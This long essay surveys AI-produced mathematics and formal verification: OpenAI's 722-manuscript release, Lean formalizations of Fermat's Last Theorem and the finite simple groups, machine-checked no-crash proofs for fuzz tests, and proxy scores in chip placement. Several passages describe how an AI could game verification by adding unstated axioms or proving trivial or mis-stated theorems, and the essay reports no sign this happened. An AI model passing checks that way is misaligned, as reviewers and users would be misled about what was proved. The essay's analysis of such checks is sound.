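On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an internal AI model. They cover 372 open problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so that OpenAI had given the model (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions,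 or 6% of the problems it tried.

Some of these problems are famous. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the results in computer science and combinatorics, including a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps and a proof that five colours are too few to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ in colour. In number theory, the model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), wrote that a human who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. The mathematician Tim Santens, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of the result as "complete science fiction".

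Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues convert that, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000, excluding failed attempts. If a failed attempt cost the same as a successful one, each of the 372 results cost about eleven times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000.

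The cost per problem varied enormously. In August an earlier model found solutions to ten problems for about $2,000 in all, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A month later OpenAI used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing on a single question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes the Navier–Stokes figures from *Scientific American*.

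OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the October release. One contained a sign error, and the other two used a construction that the error invalidated. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, points out in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that none of the three came with Lean code. About 45% of the papers in the release did. Lean would have caught the sign error, so such errors are much more likely in the other 55%, and OpenAI warns in its release notes that some of the unformalized results could have problems. By 10 October another 14 papers had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

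### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Since 2024 Buzzard has led an effort to formalize a proof in Lean, which people expected to take years. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized one in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code.

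At 50 lines to the page, that code would fill 260,000 pages, thirteen times the length Wigderson guessed for a proof with every logical step written out. Wigderson also imagined that a simple program could check such a proof in a second. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking the code, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Dozens of copies of Claude worked on the proof in parallel. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. If theorem T follows from theorems A and B, one agent can prove that implication while two others prove A and B, and none needs to read the others'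 proofs. The platform also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which saves compiling time, and attaches a plain-language description to each statement so that agents can find and reuse it.

The agents therefore had to write specifications as well as proofs. They stated and proved 30,300 theorems, about 800 of which the final proof didn't need. Peng contributed only occasional instructions, such as asking for a certain theorem soon. This is evidence against the strongest form of the second forecast, in which machines solve problems and people state them. But the agents could test their intermediate theorems by using them, since a badly stated one is useless for proving the next. Nobody has to audit these theorems, because it is enough that Lean accepts the final theorem and that the final theorem is the right one.

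### Formalizing the finite simple groups

A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them takes up about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 people. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that formalized the whole proof in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work drew on 715 papers and books, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that Axiom divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

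Few people doubted either theorem, but the second project found mistakes. Most were typographical errors, slips in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also had to resolve 34 more serious departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Huxiu explains that a proof published in 1986 relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new theorem that avoids the gap. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

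Both projects had a company's resources behind them, so smaller efforts are better evidence for the first forecast, that people will formalize more. Anthropic researchers used agents on three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI to verify research papers in Lean and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. Buzzard, who introduces the post, suspects he would not have believed it in 2024.

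### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

In November Buzzard set out four questions to ask before accepting that Lean has verified a result, especially if AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* restates all four:

1. Does the statement in the code match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

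The last three questions can be answered automatically. Lean checks a proof when it compiles the code, so uncompiled code proves nothing yet. An axiom is something Lean accepts without proof, so an AI could "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom. The kernel is the small program at the core of Lean that does the checking, and a second one helps because the first has had a bug that let false proofs through. Lean's Comparator tool, described on Reservoir, automates much of this. It takes the statement from one file, the proof from another, and a list of permitted axioms, and can run a second kernel.

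The first question usually needs a person. Buzzard's example is a plausible attempt to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile the statement, because a false statement can be well formed, but it will not compile a proof of it.

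This specification error is fairly safe, because the false statement has no proof and a good solver would find the counterexample at once. An error that makes the theorem trivial is worse. Suppose the author tries to exclude the zeros by requiring a, b and c to be odd. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is even and cⁿ is odd, so the two sides can never be equal. Lean would accept the one-line proof, but the theorem is of no interest. Anthropic guarded against both kinds of error by using a comparator to confirm that Claude had proved Fermat's Last Theorem as it is stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

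Most of OpenAI's results have no ready-made statement like that. Lean code accompanies 290 of the theorems, but Buzzard found that for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026) suspects that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were unfinished. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees "Lean code available" could easily assume that it does.

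Even a faithful statement may be too long to check comfortably. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers, addition and powers. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond what Mathlib contains. The statement that Axiom proved depends on a 250,000-line library written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines hold the relevant definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

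Buzzard considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence that no wrong definition left a simple group off the list, because the claim that the list is complete would then be false and no proof would compile. But if a definition let in something extra, the list would still contain every simple group, and the proof could still go through. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) builds many of the groups separately, including 15 of the 26 exceptional ones, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. Someone could use these constructions to check Axiom's definitions for such errors, though that would leave 11 exceptional groups unchecked, including the largest, the Monster.

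Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages against the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an axiom that the pages hadn't mentioned. Thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved. None of these problems was in the logic of the proofs, but this is a small sample from one website. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically done the same for OpenAI's release, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

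### Understanding the proofs

Mathematicians have complained far more about proofs that nobody understands than about the time it takes to check statements. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that "a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it". The seven are experienced formalizers and mostly hopeful about AI. In February the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group found the AI's code so hard to clean up that it threw the code away and started again, still with plenty of help from AI. Buzzard is also continuing his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows a more modern proof.

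A formal proof of a theorem people already believe is useful mainly for what they can build on it. Avigad and colleagues consider a poor formalization of existing results "worse than no formalization at all". For a new result, correctness matters more, and they accept that Lean played a key part in showing that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution was right, because the written proof is mostly incomprehensible. They also find most of the October write-ups impenetrable and say that many of the papers differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways.

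They praise two other AI results from 2026. One is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The other is Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of primes. Other mathematicians understood both results and built on them, so AI proofs don't have to be obscure. Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favourite tricks in the October solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

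Mathematicians disagree about how much a certificate is worth without understanding. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values the reliability of mathematics most, because science and civilization depend on it. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman argues that mathematicians build their intuition by doubting claims and trying to refute them, and that a certificate lets them skip this.

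Which of them is right depends on what the proof is for. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use a certificate as it stands, but a mathematician trying to prove new theorems needs to understand the idea behind the proof. Better writing might make some of those ideas easier to follow, and OpenAI has promised clearer exposition in future releases.

### Questions and credit

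People had already posed the 4,000 problems, many of them decades ago. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that an AI ranked as most important, or 18% of the list in one evening. If releases like this continue, mathematicians will need new questions much sooner than they expected.

There is little evidence so far on whether AI can supply good ones. Axiom's new theorem arose from a specific gap in the old argument. Terence Tao expects a division of labour called "big mathematics" (quoted in Willison 2026), in which large groups split a problem into pieces, people do the creative parts, and AI does most of the technical work. The Fermat project already looks somewhat like this, except that Claude also did most of the splitting.

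Learning to ask questions may also get harder. The Straits Times reports fears that AI will undermine peer review and the value of graduate study. Graduate students have usually learned research by working for years on a modest open problem, and a solver might now solve one in an afternoon. Students could still work on such a problem for practice, but the answer might do less to help them get a job.

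Disputes over credit have caused the most anger. Mathematicians objected to how OpenAI obtained the Navier–Stokes result and how it credited the ideas behind it. Friedman dislikes that all the October papers list "OpenAI" as the author, and thinks it premature to call problems solved on the day the solutions appear. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. An independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI followed some of the group's recommendations on publishing, but not that one. It replied that it needs to evaluate its internal models to speed up the development of tools for science.

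The objection is partly practical. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so researchers can't see how it found the others or try variations. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion". If the remaining work is mostly reading and explaining, mathematicians will have to decide how much credit it deserves, because most prestige has so far gone to whoever proved the theorem.

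### How much carries over to other fields

Mathematics has had an easier time than most fields will. Its theorems have exact statements, and checking a proof requires no measurements. The part that people must audit is also tiny compared with the part that machines can check. For the finite simple groups, it is about 5,600 lines out of more than 43 million. Theorem statements also don't change the way customers' requirements do. Fermat wrote his down around 1637, and it is still the same.

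OpenAI could also count a solution to any problem as a success. With 4,000 problems to try, a 9% success rate produces hundreds of results. An engineer usually needs the answer to one particular problem, and a 9% chance of getting it is too low to plan a project around.

Smith's gap between model and world also remains after the Navier–Stokes proof. The proof shows that a fluid's speed in the equations can grow without bound in a finite time. Real water never does this, so the equations must stop describing it accurately before that point. An engineer would still need experiments to find out where that happens.

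Mathematics has been a mild test of the third forecast. The known faults in OpenAI's release are ordinary mistakes and code that proves less than a reader might assume, and there is no sign that the model exploited a badly stated theorem. If it had, the usual harm would have been some wasted reading time. Factories and hospitals act on answers in ways that pure mathematicians seldom do, so the same kind of error could do far more damage there.

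The way the agents divided their work should carry over more easily. Any project whose parts have exact statements can use a graph like Prove2Me's, and de Moura's proposal for combining proofs about separate pieces of software has much the same structure. But few programs have a final theorem as short as Fermat's for people to check.

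## Software, where proof costs are falling

Few programs can be specified by a theorem as short as Fermat's, but many have tests that someone can turn into theorems. *Fuzzing* tests a program by running it on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries, which other programs use as building blocks. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification startup, published a study in which Claude proved that many of these tests could never fail.

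The study covers 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

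### From a random test to a theorem

Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short function that takes a string of bytes and hands it to some part of the library, such as the code that reads an image file. Turning the test into a theorem takes four steps:

1. A compiler turns the test and the library into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set.
2. The theorem states that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on a formal model of the processor and of Linux. A crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code) would make the theorem false.
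3. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude gets stuck, either the program has a bug or Claude hasn't found the right argument yet. If there is a bug, Claude patches the program and resumes the proof.

A proof has to establish facts that hold for whole groups of inputs, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits and they can't be checked one at a time.

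Suppose a program stores input in a 1,000-byte buffer. It reads a four-byte number n, rejects the input if n is more than 1,000, and otherwise copies the next n bytes to the start of the buffer and writes a zero after them to mark the end. If n is exactly 1,000, the zero goes one byte past the end of the buffer. A fuzzer that picked n at random would hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, though real fuzzers use better methods to choose inputs.

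A proof that the last step is safe requires n to be at most 999, but the program's check guarantees only that n is at most 1,000. The bug is the one case in between, n = 1,000. If the patched program also rejects 1,000, the proof succeeds.

One of the real bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Category Labs, which has verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain, also used formal verification to find bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Formal verification can catch unlikely cases that a reviewer overlooks, because a proof assistant rejects a proof that leaves a case out.

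For a library that Claude had to patch, the guarantee applies to the patched version, so users benefit only if the maintainers adopt the patch. Claude failed to prove some targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

### What the proofs cost

By Anthropic's figures, one test with 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof and more than 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. That is about 1,600 lines of proof for each line of C, compared with 23 for seL4. One likely reason for the higher ratio is that the proofs cover machine code, including standard library code that the compiler adds to every program. OpenNET reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions typically needs 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per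 instruction.

At an average price of $1 to $10 per million tokens, 100 million tokens would cost $100 to $1,000, or 26 cents to $2.56 per line of C. Verifying seL4 cost $330 per line. This comparison overstates the savings, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, while the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. The new figure also excludes failed attempts and the work of building the models of RISC-V and Linux. Even so, at a few dollars per line, verification would become worth its cost for a great deal of software.

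Proofs also require less expert labour than they used to. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found that an earlier version of Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but needed a person to act as project manager. Jason Gross of Theorem told VentureBeat that people with PhDs used to write proofs, and "now, AI writes all of it". Other projects report smaller savings. Lean FRO describes the verification of the borrow checker for Move, a blockchain programming language. The checker stops programs from using the same piece of data in conflicting ways. Verifying it took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it, so AI made the work four or five times faster.

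Proofs also have to be updated when the program changes. Linux kernel maintainers raised this issue when Runtime Verification proposed to verify part of Binder, a driver that passes messages between programs. According to Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code*, they asked whether the translation from Rust into Lean could be kept up to date or would be a one-time copy.

### What the theorem leaves out

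A program that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy the no-crash theorem, so the proof doesn't show whether an image library decodes images correctly. It also covers only the library code that the test can reach, and a library can have plenty of code that no test runs.

The proofs also rely on a simplified model of the machine. The programs in the study run one task at a time, have a fixed amount of memory and contain all the code they need. Real programs often run several tasks at once and load shared libraries as they start. OpenNET lists both practices, along with faulty hardware, as sources of failure that the proofs don't address.

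Most people who use these libraries run them on x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers, or ARM processors, which are common in phones, rather than on RISC-V. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are working on x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a Lean proof that covers a run of a small Linux program from the moment the system starts it until it exits. He believes it is the first published proof of its kind for x86 and glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

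The function strcmp, which every C library has and which checks whether two pieces of text are the same, shows how much harder this is. In musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used, it compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four jumps. On Zellic's processor, glibc selects a version hand-written for speed, with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Even a very simple program runs this code, because glibc calls strcmp while starting up. Before reaching its own first line, a plain C program on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as it would on RISC-V with musl.

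Leip's theorem is also narrower than "the program works". It proves that every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way. The program may still crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up, although the theorem limits what it can do in the meantime. The proof assumes one particular processor model, an operating system on which memory requests never fail, and no outside interference. The project was about six weeks old when Zellic published, so some of these limits may not last long.

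Proving properties of compiled programs removes the compiler from the trusted base, and one processor model serves every programming language. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that this helps but still considers the trusted base huge, since it includes the models of the processor and of Linux. He wants people to say which properties of software they have proved instead of calling it "formally verified". He thinks people could once assume that a verified property wasn't trivial, because researchers' reputations depended on meeting a high standard, and because reviewers and later users examined the results. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, and reviewers can't keep up.

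### Proving that a program does its job

Anthropic and Theorem also attempted a stronger kind of result. Claude proved that the zlib decompression code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, a public standard for compressed data. One of the standard's machine-checkable rules is that the first two bytes, read as a single number, must be a multiple of 31. These bytes are often 120 and 156, which give 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, or 996 × 31.

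Conformance to the standard is a different guarantee from the one proved for the lean-zip library, which is that decompressing any compressed file returns the original. A program with its own private format could meet lean-zip's guarantee and still be unable to open anyone else's files. Conforming to the standard lets programs written by different people exchange data. Someone still had to translate the standard from English into Rocq, but the people who wrote the standard had decided long before what the code should do.

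Most programs have no such standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. Python has no official formal definition, so the description needed testing too. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the version most people use. The results agreed 99.95% of the time. The roughly 850 programs with different results all involved unusual cases that the researchers already knew about. The proof alone could not have revealed those differences, because the interpreter and the description would have been wrong in the same way.

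Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), published in November, proved security properties that users of a messaging app want. The proofs cover the compiled code of libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal's messages. One property is forward secrecy, which means a thief who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after a break-in.

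An AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and other agents then worked on the proofs by themselves. Lean accepted a proof only if it matched a specification that people had approved. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on specifications and a processor model that readers have to trust, which together run to about 26,000 lines. That is only 0.4% of the total, but it would fill a 520-page book at 50 lines a page.

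EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small program built around the library for one-to-one conversations, not all of libsignal. Cryptographic proofs also generally assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. If a solver could solve those problems quickly, the theorems would still be true, but Signal's messages would no longer be private.

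The zlib and Signal projects both started from properties that experts had spent years defining in public, which fits the second forecast fairly well. Claude could verify 123 libraries in weeks because the fuzz tests already existed and "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. The projects that verified more than this needed a standard, a reference program or people to approve the specification.

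### Bugs that no general test detects

Suppose an online shop numbers its invoices and shows an invoice to any customer who types its number into the address bar. Customers can read one another's invoices, but the program never crashes or accesses memory it shouldn't, and it would satisfy every theorem in Anthropic's study of the 123 libraries. To recognize the fault, someone has to know the rule that customers may see only their own invoices.

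Security researchers call it a *logic bug* when software breaks a rule about how it should work, often one that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) tested four ways of finding such bugs with language models, first on known historical cases and then on bugs nobody had reported. The simplest methods worked best. Models seem fairly good at detecting when a program does something its developers wouldn't want.

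One way to make this more systematic is to have the model infer the rules and then test them. Anthropic had earlier built an agent that read function names, comments and documentation, worked out what the code was supposed to do, and wrote tests for it. From a function called "remove_duplicates", such an agent might infer that no item should appear twice in the result. If a test fails, either the code or the inferred rule is wrong, and a person usually has to decide which.

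Keles compares software to a car. Databases are like the engine, which has clear requirements, while user interfaces are more like the seats, which have no formula for being good. Proofs will probably spread from components like databases to the rest of the software. The invoice rule is easier to specify than it looks, because it is easy to state once someone has thought of it. AWS already proves rules of that sort for Cedar, its access-control engine. A shop could do the same, but it would have to write down who may see what for every page.

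### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Finding a crash is also a formally specified problem. The answer is an input that makes the program fail, and anyone can check it by running the program. Theori, a security company, entered a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which AI systems had to produce such inputs, called "proofs of vulnerability", and patches. Attackers can use the same solvers, and they don't need a specification of what the program is supposed to do.

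Newer models also rely less on luck to find bugs. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 searched much as a human researcher would, for example by reading past fixes and checking for similar mistakes elsewhere. Its successor, Claude Mythos, scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reports that reviewers had checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that more than 90% were real.

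Fixing them has been much slower. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of the flaws, according to The Decoder (2026). A serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

A simple model shows why the speed of fixing matters so much. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders have equally good solvers, each with the same chance p of finding any given flaw. Defenders search first and fix a share r of what they find. Attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that is still there. If the searches are independent, the chance of that is

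1 − (1 − p(1 − rp))¹⁰⁰

| Chance of finding each flaw, p | Attackers get in if defenders fix everything they find | Attackers get in if defenders fix nine-tenths of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 10% | almost 100% |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better solvers help attackers at first and then help defenders. Weak solvers find almost no flaws for either side. With stronger solvers, each side finds many flaws that the other has missed, and attackers need only one. With very strong solvers, defenders find and fix almost all the flaws before attackers can use them. But if defenders leave a tenth of the known flaws unfixed, attackers with strong solvers get in nearly every time.

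The model underestimates how well defenders would do in one respect, because two solvers built on similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws. Defenders who searched first would therefore remove more of the flaws attackers would find. But the model also overestimates defenders, who often don't get to search first and whose users may take months to install a patch. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

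A finished proof is the best result for defenders because it rules out every flaw of one kind. For crashes, it puts defenders in the bottom row of the table, provided the model of the machine is right. It doesn't help against logic bugs, where an attacker needs one example of misbehaviour and the defender has no complete list of rules to prove.

Defenders therefore probably gain more in software that has mostly memory errors as its worst flaws and that its owners can change quickly, such as web browsers and cloud services. Attackers probably gain more against software that few people maintain, such as volunteer-run libraries and the software in home routers and other devices that rarely get updates. For those systems, AI that finds bugs does more harm than good until someone can also write, review and install the fixes. Claude wrote patches in the study with Theorem, which may help, but a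 maintainer still has to check that a patch hasn't broken something else. A proof that the code won't crash isn't enough, because a patch that makes a library reject half its legitimate inputs could still pass.

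## Chip design, where some steps are exact and others are scored by proxy

A software company can patch a bug after release, but a chip maker can't rewire chips it has already sold. Chip designers therefore had good reason to check their work by machine long before AI could write proofs. Some design steps have an exact test, others rely on a model that engineers trust, and placement relies on a score that often doesn't match the quality of the finished chip.

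### From requirements to silicon

Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, describe the usual order of work, which the table simplifies.

| Step | What engineers produce | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A description of functions, speed, power and size, mostly in ordinary language | Very little |
| Logic description | Code that defines what the circuit does in each clock cycle | Exactly, any property that someone has written down |
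| Synthesis | A list of logic gates and their connections | Exactly, whether the gates compute the same thing as the code |
| Placement | A position for every component | Exactly, whether components overlap; by proxy, whether the layout is good |
| Routing | A path for every wire | Exactly, whether the wires match the list of connections and obey the factory's rules |
| Timing | A calculation of when each signal arrives | By a trusted model, whether every signal is on time |
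| Manufacture | The chip | Nothing by calculation; engineers have to measure real chips |

A chip's clock ticks at a fixed interval, and each signal has to reach its destination before the next tick. If the interval is 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and a signal needs 1,100, it arrives 100 picoseconds late. The timing program adds up the delays of the gates and wires on each path. It takes those delays from a trusted model of the manufacturing process.

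Engineers often have to go back a step. If no placement gets the signals there on time, someone may have to rewrite the logic.

### Checking that two circuits agree

Synthesis tools change a circuit to make it smaller or faster. For example, a tool might replace "(a and b) or (a and c)", which needs three gates, with "a and (b or c)", which needs two. *Equivalence checking* tests whether such a change preserves the circuit's outputs. The checker feeds the same inputs to both circuits and adds a gate that outputs 1 if their results differ. A SAT solver then searches for an input that makes this gate output 1. None of the eight possible inputs in this example does, so the circuits are equivalent. For large circuits, the checker usually proves that smaller matching parts agree, then uses those results to prove that larger parts do.

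The check uses the old circuit as the specification, so if the old circuit is wrong, a new one that passes is wrong in the same way.

*Property checking* tests a circuit against a rule. Suppose two processors share a memory, and the rule is that they never both have access in the same clock cycle. The checker searches for a sequence of inputs that leads from the circuit's starting state to a state that breaks the rule. The search can be hard because a circuit with only 100 one-bit memory cells has up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. The rule can also be too weak. A circuit that never gives either processor access would pass, so engineers also need a rule such as "every request succeeds within four cycles."

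### Intel's division bug

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the Pentium returned 1.33374. The processor used a table to work out the digits of each answer, and five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0.

Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions, so a billion random tests would have had about a 10% chance of finding it. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed one. After a public outcry, it offered them to everyone and took a charge of $475 million. Verifying the seL4 kernel cost $2.9 million, so the same money would have paid for more than 160 verification projects at that price.

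Division was also unusually easy to specify, because a published standard for computer arithmetic already defined the correct answer. Intel and AMD used machine-checked proofs for division and other arithmetic in later processors. This supports the first forecast, that engineers formalize when it is worthwhile, but arithmetic is a favourable case, because the mistake cost the company that made it an enormous amount and most of the specification already existed.

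### How a program scores a placement

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, and each block may contain millions of small logic gates and hundreds of large components, mainly memories. Placement programs often position the large components first, because these limit where everything else can go. A good placement keeps wires short, leaves room for them and lets signals arrive on time.

Engineers can't measure most of this until they have placed the gates and routed the wires. According to Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, commercial tools take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement. Evaluating 10,000 placements one after another at that speed would take 82 years. The Google researchers therefore trained their placement program on a score that a computer can calculate quickly:

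proxy cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

A lower score is better. Congestion estimates how many wires will need the same space, density measures how tightly components are packed, and λ and γ are weights that people choose.

The program also has to estimate wire length, because the wires don't have routes yet. For each group of connected points, it draws the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds the rectangle's width to its height. If the points are at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

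The formula leaves out timing. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) explains that timing is hard to predict at this stage because it depends on later decisions, such as which wires get direct routes.

### A lower cost and a worse chip

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised in late 2025) compares several ways of placing the same components, using commercial tools to find out how good each resulting chip would be. Two layouts for a processor called BlackParrot show how the proxy can fail. A human expert produced one, and the other came from simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes, keeps most improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

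| | Annealing | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length (estimated, rescaled) | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Congestion | 0.936 | 1.260 |
| Density | 0.711 | 1.158 |
| **Proxy cost**, with both weights at 0.5 | **0.878** | **1.263** |
| Actual wire length after routing | 28.9 metres | 25.9 metres |
| Power | 4.51 watts | 4.47 watts |
| Delay of the latest signal past the deadline | 230 picoseconds | 97 picoseconds |

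The annealed layout has a 30% lower proxy cost, but the human layout makes a better chip on all three final measures. Both layouts miss the target clock interval of 1,300 picoseconds (about 769 MHz), but the human one could run at about 716 MHz and the annealed one at about 654 MHz.

Changing the weights wouldn't fix this. The wire-length terms are equal, and the annealed layout has less congestion and density, so it scores better with any positive weights. The human layout scored worse because of crowding that turned out to be harmless, since the tools routed both layouts without breaking the factory's rules.

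To see how common such disagreements are, Cheng and colleagues compared the proxy cost with the final results for 30 layouts of another processor. Their correlations imply that, when two of these layouts are compared, the one with the lower proxy cost has shorter final wires about 70% of the time and lower power 66% of the time. It does better on the timing of its latest signal 53% of the time, little better than chance. All 30 layouts already had fairly low costs, so the proxy may still be good for rejecting terrible layouts. But the low-cost range is the one that matters, because a strong solver produces low-cost layouts.

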